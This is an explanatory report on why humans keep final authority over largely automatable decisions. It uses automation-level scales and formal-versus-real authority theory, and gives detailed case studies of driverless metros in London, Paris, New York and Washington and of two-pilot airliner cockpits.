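# Where Automated Decision-Making Has Stayed Contested for Decades

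## What does it mean to hand a decision to a machine?

Automated decision-making is the use of a machine, today almost always a computer, to make or carry out a decision that a person would otherwise make. A thermostat does this when it switches on a boiler, and so does the software that blocks a suspicious card payment. Nobody asks for a person to approve either decision. In a few fields, machines have been able to do much of the job for decades, but a person still makes the final decision, and people still argue about whether that is right. The five main cases are metro driving, airline cockpits, criminal sentencing, the launch of nuclear weapons and the physician's signature.

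Handing over a decision can mean several things. A bank hands over some of the decision when it lets software suggest which loans to grant, and much more when it lets the software grant them. In the 1970s, engineers developed a vocabulary for the steps in between. Economists later distinguished holding power on paper from actually using it. Both ideas are needed to understand the five fields.

### From advice to action

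The engineers' vocabulary comes from work on undersea robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people operate remote-controlled seabed vehicles equipped with mechanical arms and sensors. The two MIT researchers proposed a ten-level scale to describe how such a system divides work between the operator and a computer.

At level 1 the human does all the deciding. At levels 2 to 4 the computer advises. It lists the options at level 2, recommends one at level 3, and at level 4 selects an action that the human may or may not take. At level 5 it selects an action and carries it out if the human approves. At level 6 it selects an action, informs the human in time to stop it, and goes ahead unless the human objects. From level 7 upwards it acts alone, and the levels differ mainly in what it tells the human. At level 7 it always reports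 what it did, at level 8 it reports only if the human asks, and at level 9 it reports only if its program determines that the human should know. At level 10 the computer also determines whether to do the job.

Most disputes in the five fields are about levels 5 to 7. Level 5 is what people usually mean by sign-off, where a human must approve the machine's output before it takes effect. If the human does nothing, the output is blocked at level 5 but takes effect at level 6. The computer, the person and the information can be the same at both levels, which then differ only in what happens when the person is busy, asleep or unsure.

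Final authority is the power to make a decision take effect, or to stop it, without anyone else's consent. A human has it up to level 5, and the machine has it from level 7. At level 6 the human has it only until the time allowed for objecting runs out, and ten seconds is little use to someone who needs ten minutes to judge the case.

Sheridan came to agree that a single ladder leaves things out, and he was surprised at how seriously people had taken the levels. In 2000 he, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens split the work into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, carrying it out), each of which designers can automate to a different degree. A warning system may gather and analyse radar data with no human help and still leave the choice entirely to an officer. Critics also object that a ladder makes it look as if any control the machine gains must be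 lost by the human.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) grades the risks of AI agents (software that takes actions on a user's behalf) that companies build for their own use. It traces a line from the undersea automation scale, through the levels of driving automation for cars, to AI agents. Railways have their own grades of automation, from GoA1 (a driver runs the train by hand, with automatic protection against errors) to GoA4 (the train can run with no staff on board).

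In one of the newest scales, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) sort agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They argue that a developer chooses the level, and can choose it separately from the agent's capability. A developer can instruct a very capable agent to consult its user before each action, or let a weak one run unattended if its only tool is a calculator. The level at which a system runs is therefore poor evidence of the level at which it could run. This also applies to older systems such as trains, which may keep a driver they don't need or run without one on simple software.

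### Authority on paper and authority in practice

The levels describe what the rules allow each party to do, but not whether the person with the right to refuse ever uses it. The standard source on that question is a paper about companies, *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997). It defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. Often one party has formal authority while another has real authority, even when no computer is involved. Shareholders elect a company's directors but have limited control over them. The top executives may dominate the board that is supposed to supervise them, and those executives often rubber-stamp the projects that the divisions send up.

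A superior can always reverse a subordinate's decision, but she will hold back if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly what she wants. If she chose an alternative without knowing enough about it, she could end up far worse off than if she had accepted his.

Suppose a bank's rules forbid any loan without a loan officer's signature. Software scores each application and recommends an answer, and over the past year the officer has signed every recommendation. Her signatures don't show who decided on the loans. She may have studied each file and agreed each time, in which case she made the decisions, or she may have read none of them and left the same paperwork.

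Aghion and Tirole's model gives a way to work out which is likelier, and why. The superior learns enough to judge a case for herself with probability E, and then gets her best outcome, worth B. Otherwise she depends on the subordinate, who has something to recommend with probability e. His favourite is worth only a fraction α of her best outcome to her, because his aims differ somewhat from hers. If neither of them knows anything, nothing happens. Her expected payoff is therefore

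E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − the cost of her looking.

The model applies to the loan officer if the software is treated as her subordinate. She receives sixty files a day and has time to study six, so E is 0.1. Suppose the software has a recommendation for 95% of files, and its choices are worth 90% of what her own well-informed choices would be. Signing its recommendations on the files she hasn't read brings her total to about 0.87 of B, not counting her effort, compared with 0.10 if she refuses to sign anything unread. She therefore signs, which is the sensible choice. She has formal authority over all sixty files. She has real authority over the six she studied, even though she agreed with the software on them, and the software has real authority over about 51 of the others.

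The equation implies that better software weakens the human check and leaves her deciding less, even if no rule changes. Studying a file instead of signing it unread gains her B × (1 − e × α), which here comes to 14.5% of B. If e and α both rise to 0.99, the gain drops to 2%. If a proper look still takes her as much time as before, she has much less reason to take one.

Aghion and Tirole list other conditions that shift real authority downwards, including overload and urgency. Their example is an outside member of a thesis jury who waits until the thesis is finished to get involved, and by then has little choice but to accept it.

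The subordinate in their theory is a person with a career and perks to think of. A loan program has neither, but its recommendations can still diverge from what the bank wants. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) applies the theory to commercial AI models and argues that a system that sets the menu of options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. Park adds a third party, the vendor, whose training fixes limits that the customer can neither see nor loosen. Park tested whether models would reverse their advice in twenty two-option scenarios when the circumstances gave them good reason to. Meta's Llama was substantially less able to do so after its alignment training (the stage at which a developer fits a model to chosen values, such as safety and honesty) than before it. The evidence on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models is weaker, since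 Park had no earlier versions to compare, but they were about as rigid or more so. Some of the real authority over the bank's loans may therefore have passed to the vendor.

One reason from economics to leave the formal right to decide with a person, even when the software is good, is that people put in more effort when the decision is theirs. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Athey, Bryan and Gans use a short model to weigh an AI whose choices better fit the employer's aims against the need to keep a human motivated to learn about the case. In the model, an employer who wants that effort is more likely to leave the decision with the human. The same employer also invests less in making the AI reliable, presumably because people stop examining cases once the machine is nearly always right.

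An approval can also be too weak to count as one. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for human-AI research groups, treats human approval as substantive only if the approver can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for more checks, and actually override the recommendation or escalate it. (An override is a human decision that departs from what the machine recommended or would have done.) Without those powers, approval risks becoming a formality, and the approver may be blamed for outcomes they could not control. The bank's rules give the loan officer all of these powers, but she only has time to use them on six files a day.

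### What makes a domain contested

In this report, a domain is contested if automation has been workable for about twenty years or more, a human keeps final authority in at least some major places, and people still disagree about the arrangement. The first criterion excludes fields where humans remain only because the technology is new. The third excludes fields where everyone has accepted the arrangement, whatever it is.

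The London Underground passes the tests. According to *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), a statistical brief from UITP, the international association of public transport, metro automation began in 1981, and by the end of 2023, 60 of the 202 urban areas with a metro had at least one fully automated line. London has not converted any Tube line, although Grant Shapps, a former British transport secretary, points out in an opinion piece that the city's Docklands Light Railway has had driverless trains since 1987. These facts satisfy the first two tests.

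As for the third, LBC reported in early 2026 that Laila Cunningham, the Reform party's candidate for mayor, had pledged to automate every Tube train unless the unions and the transport authority "start working for Londoners". The RMT, which represents drivers and station staff, told the Morning Star that any such move would meet "mass industrial action over a sustained period of time". In late November 2026 the RMT announced a 24-hour drivers' strike in *Tube drivers' strike to go ahead*, but the dispute was over working arrangements, not automation.

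UITP records that six automated lines came into operation in Riyadh in 2025. The technology is the same and just as old, so the city passes the first test. It fails the second because the control system can move a train without a driver's consent. Staff in a control room can presumably still halt the service, so we need to specify which decision is at issue. A city can automate the driving of each train and keep a human in charge of closing the line.

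The tests apply to whole fields as well as to single cities. Metro driving is a contested field because it is contested in London and similar cities, whatever happens in Riyadh. Here are the five fields side by side.

| Domain | The decision | When automation first became workable | Who holds final authority today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metro driving | When a train starts, how fast it runs, when it stops | 1981 | A driver on most lines; the control system on fully automated ones |
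| Airline cockpits | How to fly the aircraft, and what to do when something fails | 1960s, for landing | The captain |
| Criminal sentencing | What punishment an offender receives | 1920s and 1930s, for forecasting who will reoffend | A judge |
| Nuclear launch | Whether to fire | 1980s, for relaying a launch order | National leaders; in the United States, the president alone |
| Physician sign-off | What the patient has, and what treatment to give | 1970s, for reading heart traces and suggesting diagnoses | A licensed physician, in most cases |

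The dates in the third column are generous because, except for the metro's, each marks when a machine could do an important part of the job rather than all of it. Landing is one phase of a flight. A risk assessment, which is a statistical score of how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss court, does not measure how much punishment a crime deserves. Some of the people who defend human authority argue that automation is workable only when a machine can do the entire job. By that standard, most of the table's entries would be removed.

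### The candidate explanations

Even the short exchange over the Tube contains several rival accounts of why the driver is still there. Shapps blames a mayor who bows to the unions. The RMT answers that upgrading only three lines would cost about £20 billion, that the transport authority does not think it economically viable, and that it would not be safe. These accounts do not exclude one another. Across the five fields, seven explanations come up:

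- Organised workers: a union or profession whose members would lose work, or standing, can strike or lobby against the change.
- Liability: somebody has to answer for a bad outcome, and it is easier to hold a person to account than a program.
- Objection in principle: a machine should not make this kind of decision, however accurate it is.
- Catastrophic stakes: a single error could do so much harm that a long record of good performance does not reassure people.
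- Conversion cost: rebuilding an existing system so that it can work without the human costs more than it seems to be worth.
- Legal requirement: a constitution, statute or licensing rule reserves the decision for a human, and changing it needs the consent of a veto holder such as a court, regulator or legislature.
- Machines not yet good enough: the human is still there because the human still does some part of the job better.

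## Why do some metro lines still have drivers?

Trains on London's Victoria line are mostly automatic. The driver closes the doors, checks that they are clear and presses two buttons. The train then pulls out, keeps its distance from the one in front and stops at the next platform. The line has run in roughly this way since it opened in 1968, and every train still has a driver in the cab.

The grades of automation describe which jobs remain with the staff on board. An international standard, IEC 62290, defines them. In simplified form they look like this:

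| Grade | Who controls speed and stopping | Who closes the doors | Who deals with trouble on the train | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoA1 | Driver, with automatic protection | Driver | Driver | Piccadilly line, London |
| GoA2 | Control system | Driver | Driver | Victoria line, London; Line 13, Paris |
| GoA3 | Control system | Attendant among the passengers | Attendant | Docklands Light Railway, London |
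| GoA4 | Control system | Control system | Control room, or staff who travel to the train | Lines 1, 4 and 14, Paris |

At GoA2 the driver still has some final authority. She decides when to leave and can stop the train, but she decides almost nothing else about how it moves. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, each departure is at level 5, because the train stays at the platform until the driver approves. Operation between stations is closer to level 6, because the train keeps going unless the driver brakes.

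Drivers matter most at GoA2 when something goes wrong, such as a person on the track, a jammed door, smoke, or a train broken down in a tunnel. A Transport for London (TfL) spokesperson had these emergencies in mind when telling FulhamSW6 in 2020, for *Leaked Report Says Driverless Tube Trains Unviable*, that drivers "perform a fundamental safety critical role". An operator that wants to remove drivers has to find another way to handle each of these emergencies. That usually means doors along the platform edge to keep people off the track, remote monitoring, and a safe way for passengers to walk out of a tunnel. The cost depends heavily on whether the line already exists.

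### New lines and old ones

Kobe in Japan opened a driverless line in 1981, and Lille in France followed in 1983. Both cities built their lines to be driverless from the start, and most others have done the same since. By the end of 2018, there were 64 fully automated lines in 42 cities, totalling 1,026 km, according to UITP's *World Report on Metro Automation* (2020). UITP and the consultancy Roland Berger later counted 1,686 km for 2023, according to Rollingstock World's *Length of driverless metro lines can more than double by 2030*. The newest figure, over 2,300 km, comes from RATP Dev, a subsidiary of the Paris metro operator, and is reported in Railway Pro's *Study: driverless metro, the new standard for major cities*. RATP Dev expects the length to double by 2030, though it has a reason to be optimistic because its business is running automated metros.

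The industry's forecasts have a mixed record. In its 2018 count, UITP expected the length of automated metro lines to triple by 2023 if confirmed projects kept to plan, but it grew by about two thirds. An older, lower UITP forecast of 2,200 km by 2025, reported in International Railway Journal's *UITP forecasts 2200km of automated metros by 2025*, has turned out about right.

GoA4 metros made up only 9% of the world's metro length in 2023. The typical city with a driverless line has one or two of them, usually new, alongside older lines with drivers. Engineers can design platform doors, tunnel walkways and suitable signals into a new line, but on an old line they have to install them while trains carry hundreds of thousands of people a day. The dispute over drivers is therefore mainly about old lines, and Paris and London have handled theirs very differently.

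### How Paris did it

Paris opened Line 14 without drivers in 1998 and finished converting Line 1, the oldest on the network, in 2012. In 2013, RATP, which operates the metro, and the regional transport authority decided to convert Line 4, which runs for 14 km under the city and carries 700,000 passengers a day. Their stated aim was to improve service and reliability.

The work took ten years. According to Railway Gazette, RATP ordered a new train control system from Siemens in 2015, installed screens along the platform edges at all 29 stations, and moved the line to a new control centre in 2020. Testing began in 2022, and that September four driverless trains began carrying passengers alongside trains with drivers. Evening and weekend services became fully automatic in May 2023, and the last train with a driver ran that December. The project cost €480 million, or about €34 million per kilometre.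 The fleet was one of the hardest parts because the control system had to adapt its commands to three types of train.

RATP has since given Siemens the contract for Line 13, which is 24 km long with two branches in the north. Railway Gazette reports that this will be the first conversion of a steel-wheeled metro from GoA2 to GoA4. (Lines 1, 4 and 14 run on rubber tyres.) New trains will arrive from 2027, with drivers at first, and driverless running should start between late 2032 and 2035. RATP had earlier aimed for 2032.

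Paris converted Line 1 to driverless operation even though French unions are strong. In December 2019 a strike over pensions closed most of the Paris metro for weeks, while the driverless Lines 1 and 14 kept running. The unions had reason to resist automation, because a driverless line threatens their bargaining power as well as their members' jobs. RATP addressed the worry about jobs by dismissing no drivers when it converted Line 1 and moving them to other lines or into supervisory posts.

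That offer is easier to make in a large network with many lines still to staff, and even easier when the operator is short of drivers. Jean Castex, then RATP's chief executive, proposed converting Lines 7 and 8 to GoA4 too, citing difficulty in recruiting drivers as one reason. Unions still mattered in Paris, since RATP had to give its drivers something in return, but the case shows that a strong union is not enough to keep a driver in the cab when the operator wants the change and can look after the people affected.

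### How London didn't

London once had a similar plan. TfL described its history in a May 2026 reply to a freedom-of-information request, quoted in *The Funding Challenges Preventing the Original Launch Dates for the New Tube* by the transport blogger CLondoner92 (2026). In about 2010, TfL set out to buy new trains and signals for four deep lines, the Piccadilly, Central, Bakerloo and Waterloo & City, with a view to "potential driverless operation" on all but the Bakerloo, because that line shares track with other railway services north of Queen's Park. A 2014 city infrastructure plan proposed GoA4 and platform doors for the Central and Piccadilly.

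TfL then ran short of money. From 2015 the government phased out its grant to TfL, and the pandemic further weakened TfL's finances. TfL had ordered the Piccadilly line's new trains from Siemens in 2018 but put off the new signals, which still have no funding. The trains should enter service between December 2026 and June 2027, with drivers operating them by hand on the old signals. TfL has no plans for driverless trains on any line.

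Politicians kept asking for driverless Tube trains. Boris Johnson promised them within a decade when he ran for mayor in 2012, and as prime minister in 2020 he wanted to make them a condition of any further funding for TfL. During that autumn's bailout talks, Grant Shapps, then transport secretary, complained of "inadequate progress", as City AM noted in *Driverless Tube trains would cost £7bn, report shows*. A funding deal in August 2022 required TfL to help the government build a case for investment.

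TfL's leaders complied reluctantly. Andy Byford, the outgoing commissioner, told London Assembly members that it would be "a folly" to start on driverless trains before the remaining lines had modern signals, Talora reported in *TfL rejects driverless trains*. The deep Tube tunnels leave little room around the train, and Seb Dance, the deputy mayor for transport, argued that driverless running would require walkways and emergency access points, and hence "an entire tunnel widening project". Paris did not have this problem. The new Elizabeth line has these facilities, but its trains continue onto the main-line railway at both ends, which rules out driverless running.

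In November 2024 the mayor, Sadiq Khan, said that work on driverless trains "shouldn't be progressed any further". According to The Independent's *TfL axes plans for driverless trains across London Underground*, he cited a cost of billions of pounds per line. He also concluded from the experience of Paris, which had advised TfL, that the practical time to convert a line is when it is getting new trains, signals and platform doors anyway. Byford's French counterparts had similarly told TfL that they "could not have made the case for a retrofit" of the kind ministers were proposing.

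The best evidence on London's costs is a TfL business case from August 2020 that was leaked to Aslef, the drivers' union. TfL's planners put the capital cost of converting the whole network to driverless trains at over £7 billion. Extra revenue and lower running costs would reduce the net cost to £5.6 billion, Transport Network reported in *Driverless London Underground offers 'poor value for money'*. The planners found "reasonable value for money" only where the conversion was part of a full upgrade of a line and its trains.

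In *Driverless Trains on London Underground*, a summary of the document, Hawkins (2020) explains that removing the driver adds little because most of the benefit of upgrading a line comes from ordinary automatic driving at GoA2. Platform doors, and devices that fill the gap between train and platform, also help passengers considerably. TfL could install all of these and keep the driver.

Both parties to the leak had an interest in the result. TfL was negotiating with ministers who wanted it to spend money on driverless trains, and Aslef called the idea a "politically-driven fantasy". A later study, which TfL produced in April 2023 under the bailout terms, was more favourable but still gave no reason to start immediately. According to CLondoner92's summary, it found no insurmountable technical or operational barrier and "very high long-term economic value" in converting lines gradually. It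 also found that TfL would lose money overall, that the process would take a decade, and that the rail regulator would want a rigorous safety case. Conversion could have high economic value and still lose TfL money because economic value normally includes the time passengers save, which brings TfL no income.

The RMT's figure of £20 billion for three lines may well include the trains and signals, which could explain why it is so much higher than the £7 billion quoted for all the lines. Aslef's organiser on the Underground described the £7 billion as additional to the money needed to upgrade the lines. Anyone quoting a price for driverless trains in London should say whether it includes the upgrade.

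TfL's own calculations, its lost grant and its narrow tunnels were enough to stop driverless trains in London before it became clear whether a strike would have stopped them. The unions have threatened to strike, and a mayor who wanted driverless trains would have to take that seriously. Shapps's claim that the mayor is bowing to the unions might explain some of TfL's lack of enthusiasm, but it isn't needed to explain the decision.

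### Would removing the drivers pay for itself?

A rough test is to divide the cost of conversion by what the operator would save on drivers each year:

years to pay back = conversion cost ÷ (number of drivers × yearly saving per driver)

The conversion costs below are real, but the numbers of drivers and the savings are round figures for illustration. The calculations leave out interest, which would lengthen every payback period.

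| Case | Conversion cost | Drivers (assumed) | Yearly saving per driver (assumed) | Years to pay back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole Tube, nobody on board | £7bn | 3,500 | £90,000 | 22 |
| Whole Tube, a cheaper attendant on each train | £7bn | 3,500 | £30,000 | 67 |
| Paris Line 4, nobody on board | €480m | 200 | €70,000 | 34 |

In London, the realistic option is a train with no driver but a member of staff on board. TfL's planners assumed in 2020 that every train would still need one, and the 2023 study kept that assumption for the foreseeable future. According to a leaked document quoted by The Independent, the savings from removing drivers would be "offset by increased maintenance costs" for safety systems, surveillance and fencing. On TfL's figures, the investment would never pay for itself. It would cost £7 billion and recover about £1.4 billion, a fifth of the outlay, leaving a net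 cost of £5.6 billion.

The Paris row is more surprising. If the assumptions are anywhere near right, savings on drivers' wages would take a generation to cover the cost of automating Line 4. RATP went ahead anyway because a driverless line can add trains at short notice without finding extra drivers, and Line 4 can now run trains as little as 85 seconds apart. These benefits are worth more on a crowded line, and Line 4 carries about 50,000 passengers a day per kilometre of route. The Tube as a whole carries something like 4 million a day on 400 km, or about 10,000 per kilometre. Some Tube lines are much busier than that average, and they would be the places to start automating.

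Evidence from a wider group of metros is older and more favourable. For *Impacts of Unattended Train Operations (UTO) on Productivity and Efficiency in Metropolitan Railways*, Cohen and colleagues (2015) surveyed and interviewed metro operators and analysed data on 23 lines. They concluded that running trains without staff on board could cut staff numbers by 30% to 70%. The saving in wages was less certain, because some operators paid the remaining staff more. Seven metros reported that lines designed for unattended trains cost more to build, and two of them estimated an annual return of 10% to 15%.

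A return of that size would recover the money in roughly seven to ten years, far sooner than in any row of the table. This is probably partly because a new line needs only some extra equipment, whereas an old one needs rebuilding. The estimates also came from two operators assessing their own investments. They are a reason to build new lines without drivers, but they are little help in deciding whether London should convert the Northern line.

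Some operators don't take the saving even when they could. *Research: Unattended Train Operation*, from the Community of Metros, uses the term "Attended GoA4" for lines that meet the full GoA4 specification but still carry an attendant on every train, for instance to help passengers. These trains would leave with or without the attendant, whereas a Docklands Light Railway train can't leave until the attendant closes the doors. A passenger might not notice that only the Docklands attendant has any authority over the train's departure. A city can therefore automate the driving completely and still keep staff on board to reassure people.

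### New York and the second person on the train

In New York, the dispute is about conductors rather than drivers. Most of the city's subway trains have two crew members, an operator who drives and a conductor who rides in the middle. The conductor sees passengers on and off safely and helps in emergencies, as Glassberg (2025) explains in *Gov. Kathy Hochul to make decision on changes to subway crew staffing*. On most metros elsewhere, one person does both jobs. Removing the conductor requires only cameras or mirrors and an agreement with the union, not self-driving trains.

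In 2025 the New York legislature voted to require a conductor on any train with more than two cars attached to the engine. The bill's sponsors cited safety concerns in the findings attached to the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S4091* (2025), including crowded trains stuck in tunnels or on bridges and the risk of terrorism. Legislators had introduced versions of the bill in every session since 2009 without success. The 2025 bill passed by 144 votes to 0 in the Assembly and 57 to 2 in the Senate, Trains reported in *New York governor vetoes bill requiring two-person subway crews*.

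Researchers at New York University assembled data on more than 400 transit lines around the world and found that only 6% had two operators on each train, while the rest had one or none. The NYU Marron Institute, in *Research on Subway Operators Influences New York Governor*, credits the work with giving Governor Kathy Hochul and the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the subway, a credible reply to the bill's supporters. The data are good evidence that one-person crews are workable, but they don't settle whether such crews are safe enough in New York's tunnels. A supporter of the bill told News 12 that an emergency requires one person to deal with the incident and another to help the passengers.

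Hochul vetoed the bill on 19 December 2025. She wrote that it would cost up to $10 million a year and limit what the MTA could gain from new trains and signals. The sum is small because it covers only trains that already run with one person. The MTA has used one-person crews on some services since 2005, including on the A, G, M and 5 lines and the shuttles, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Hochul will veto controversial bill mandating two operators on most subway trains* (2025). Campaigners against the bill compared it to a law requiring an operator in every lift.

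The veto did not remove conductors from trains. Most lines have two-person crews because the MTA's contract with the Transport Workers Union calls for them, as Dieterle points out in *Why Can't New York Get Rid of 2-Person Subway Crews?*. The union's international president, John Samuelsen, called the veto "futile". The contract expired on 15 May 2026, but under New York law the terms of an expired public-sector contract stay in force until the parties agree on a new one. That gives the union nearly complete power to block the conductor's removal, whatever the governor does.

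The union went back to the legislature anyway. A new version, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S9586A* (2026), exempts the services where one-person crews are already allowed. This seems to address Hochul's complaint about the $10 million, while still requiring a second crew member on all other services. Both chambers passed the bill in June 2026, but it still needed her signature, Stark-Miller (2026) reported in *Subway staffing*. Civic groups objected that it would waste much of the state's investment in modern signals, which totals $10.4 billion across two capital programmes according to figures in Reinvent Albany's *Memo of Opposition* (2026).

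The contract talks have not changed the crews so far. In late 2026 the MTA was pressing for higher healthcare contributions and tougher rules on absenteeism, according to The Chief's *TWU leader threatens to block transit worker contract over concessions*. The president of the union's local branch reached a tentative deal, with raises of 4% and 4.5% over two years, but his executive committee rejected it on 20 November. The Chief's *Local 100 contract agreement with MTA rejected by union's executive committee* cites two union sources who blamed the absenteeism penalties. Any deal, including one that eliminated conductors, would need the backing of the branch's executive board, a vote of the members and Samuelsen's written approval.

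New York still has conductors on its metro trains mostly because of the union. The technology is trivial, the cost of changing is low, and nearly every comparable system has made the change. This is a clearer example of union power than any in London, although conductors don't drive the trains.

### Washington's fifteen-year retreat

Washington's Metro has had automatic driving, with an operator in the cab, since it opened fifty years ago. In June 2009 a Red Line train ran into the back of another near Fort Totten station and killed nine people. The moving train was in automatic mode. Its operator applied the emergency brake, but too late to prevent the collision, and she was among the dead.

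Federal investigators blamed the crash on a maintenance problem in the signalling system that keeps trains apart. The equipment had failed to detect the stationary train, so the track ahead appeared clear. Metro responded by switching off automatic driving, and operators drove every train by hand for about fifteen years. Randy Clarke, who now runs Metro, said the fault had nothing to do with automatic driving, but acknowledged that the crash "paralyzed" plans to automate further (McMurray, 2026, *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human at the controls*).

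If Clarke is right, Metro went fifteen years without a technology that had not caused the accident. There was a case for caution at first, because an automatic train relies entirely on its signals and a human driver might see an obstruction sooner, but this is a weak explanation for the whole delay. David King, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, offers a political one. He argues that the public forgives private companies for failures it would not accept from a government agency, so a public railway has to keep a perfect record. Washington supports the idea that catastrophic stakes keep humans in place much more strongly than the other three cities do, because one crash there outweighed decades of ordinary service.

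Metro restored automatic driving on the Red Line in 2024 and on its other lines in 2025. In April 2026 its board backed a plan to upgrade the Red Line at a cost of nearly $1 billion. After the upgrade, trains could run with nobody in the cab from 2033 at the earliest. Clarke says workers will still have to maintain the track and respond to emergencies.

Samuelsen's union opposes such plans and calls them "a catastrophe waiting to happen". His main argument is that with no crew on board, passengers would have to get themselves out of a stranded train beside an electrified rail. London's deputy mayor raised the same serious objection about the deep Tube. Vance Tsuda, who manages Honolulu's driverless Skyline, says automation has caused no crash or injury there. He argues that full automation is safer than a mixture of human and machine, because a person can overlook an open door and clear the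 train to leave. But Skyline is elevated and opened only in 2023, so its record provides little evidence about evacuating trains from tunnels in Washington.

The first visible part of the Red Line plan is platform barriers and doors. Metro also has a more immediate reason to install them: people keep getting onto the tracks, as WTOP News reported in *Metro plans to add platform doors, barriers to Red Line* (2026). If the doors are worth installing for that reason alone, the remaining cost of removing the operator will be much lower when the question comes up in the 2030s.

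## Why do airliners still carry two pilots?

Airline pilots do little of the steering on a normal flight. One pilot usually flies the take-off by hand and switches on the autopilot soon afterwards. A computer called the flight management system, which stores the planned route, then works out the course and height. The autopilot follows them, and an automatic throttle holds the speed. Airliners have been able to land themselves since the 1960s at airports with suitable radio beams, although pilots still make most landings by hand and use the automatic system mainly in fog. The aviation magazine FLYER pictured a flight on which an Airbus A350 taxied, took off and landed itself while its two pilots held their hands just above the controls.

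The crew's work is mostly deciding and checking, and pilots, like the drivers on London's Victoria line, matter most when something goes wrong. If a passenger has a heart attack over the Atlantic, the pilots have to get medical advice, decide whether to divert, pick an airport, check the weather there and load the new route before the autopilot can follow it. They also find a way round storms, talk to air traffic control and work through the procedures when equipment fails.

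Many airliners used to carry a third person, the flight engineer, who looked after the engines, fuel and electrical systems. Airlines removed the engineer but kept the second pilot, so the two jobs can be compared.

### How airlines removed the flight engineer

Flight engineers became common as aircraft grew more complicated. Nick Komons, historian of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), described the change in the agency's staff magazine, *World* (1981). The pilots of a twin-engined DC-3 had 188 instruments and controls to attend to. The four-engined Constellation had 629, and Lockheed put 395 of them on a separate panel for an engineer. After a series of fatal crashes in 1947, regulators required an engineer on four-engined airliners weighing more than 80,000 pounds. The lack of an engineer had not caused any of the crashes, and most of them involved the 73,000-pound DC-4, which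 the rule did not cover.

Two unions then fought over the third seat. Many engineers had trained as mechanics, and the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) refused to admit them, so they formed their own union. When jets arrived in the late 1950s, ALPA insisted on a qualified pilot in every crew seat. American Airlines had already promised the third seat to its engineers. To avoid a strike, it paid an extra pilot, known in the industry as the "featherbird", to sit in a fourth seat with nothing to do.

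In 1965 the FAA dropped the weight rule and began judging each new aircraft type by its crew's workload. It approved the Boeing 737 for two pilots in 1967, but arbitrators gave United's pilots a third crew member. United flew the 737 with three people in the cockpit until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*.

The dispute reached a crisis after the FAA approved another two-person jet, the DC-9-80, in August 1980. ALPA threatened to stop work on 2 March 1981. A deal with the union averted the walkout, and President Reagan then appointed a task force on crew size, as The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* noted. J.J. O'Donnell, ALPA's president at the time, later admitted that the planned shutdown, which covered several grievances, "was about self-interest", according to ALPA's own history, *Flying the Line, Vol. 2*.

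The task force thought the union's safety concerns were genuine but rejected its case for a third crew member. McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981), in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*, concluded that two people could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that a third would not make it safer. They expected the same of the new Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310. They could compare accident records because two-person jets had been in service since the mid-1960s and accounted for 42% of scheduled US airline passenger departures by 1980.

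| US passenger jets, 1971–1980 | Two crew | Three crew |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| Crew-related accidents per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant, and it came mostly from turbulence injuries on 747s. Three-person crews did better in the last row, but the task force gave more weight to departures because most accidents happen near airports. The task force also compared 737s flown by two people with 737s flown by three and found no significant difference.

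Some of the evidence supported the union. Two-person crews more often reported straying from their assigned altitude. In 37% of the near-collisions that three-person crews reported having spotted in time, the third person saw the other aircraft first. But these reports were voluntary, and the apparent advantage did not show up in the accident record. ALPA's leaders accepted the verdict.

### What Europe tested

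Aircraft manufacturers have since approached the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) with two proposals for flying with fewer pilots. In "extended minimum-crew operations", one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept, for up to two and a half hours at a time. In "single-pilot operations", one pilot would fly the whole flight alone. EASA commissioned Dutch and German aerospace researchers to study both. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, asked whether the first proposal would be as safe as keeping two pilots in the cockpit.

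Crews tested having one pilot fly alone while the other rested, using A320 and A350 simulators. In the A320 tests, 80% of them reported high fatigue while one pilot flew alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. In the A350 tests, a pilot dealing alone with a medical emergency made a mistake in choosing where to divert, and the crew corrected it only after the second pilot returned. However, the lone pilot's workload was comfortable in the A320 tests, and crews handled an engine fire equally well after an interrupted rest, although the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. Few crews took part.

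The researchers could not find a way round several hazards:

- Incapacitation: in an older simulation, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. No single instrument can detect everything a colleague might, such as sweating or odd behaviour, and the researchers expected pilots to refuse intrusive sensors.
- Waking up: grogginess after sleep can last 35 minutes. Most pilots in the A350 tests found it hard to keep the newly woken colleague out of the work for a fixed recovery period. If the cabin suddenly lost pressure at 35,000 feet, the sleeper would have perhaps 15 seconds to wake up and put on a mask.
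- Checking: software can check some predictable tasks, but a lone pilot would have to check most other decisions without help.
- Bodily needs: the lone pilot could not leave the seat, and healthy pilots go to the toilet about every two hours.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated", which is a weaker claim than saying the arrangement is dangerous. The manufacturers had not given them details of the systems that would monitor a lone pilot or brief a pilot who has just woken, so the researchers could not estimate how well those systems would work. EASA says it needs more research and new technology before it can recommend single-pilot flying, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025). The agency had already said in January 2025 that cockpits would have to change first.

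### Why the second pilot is harder to remove

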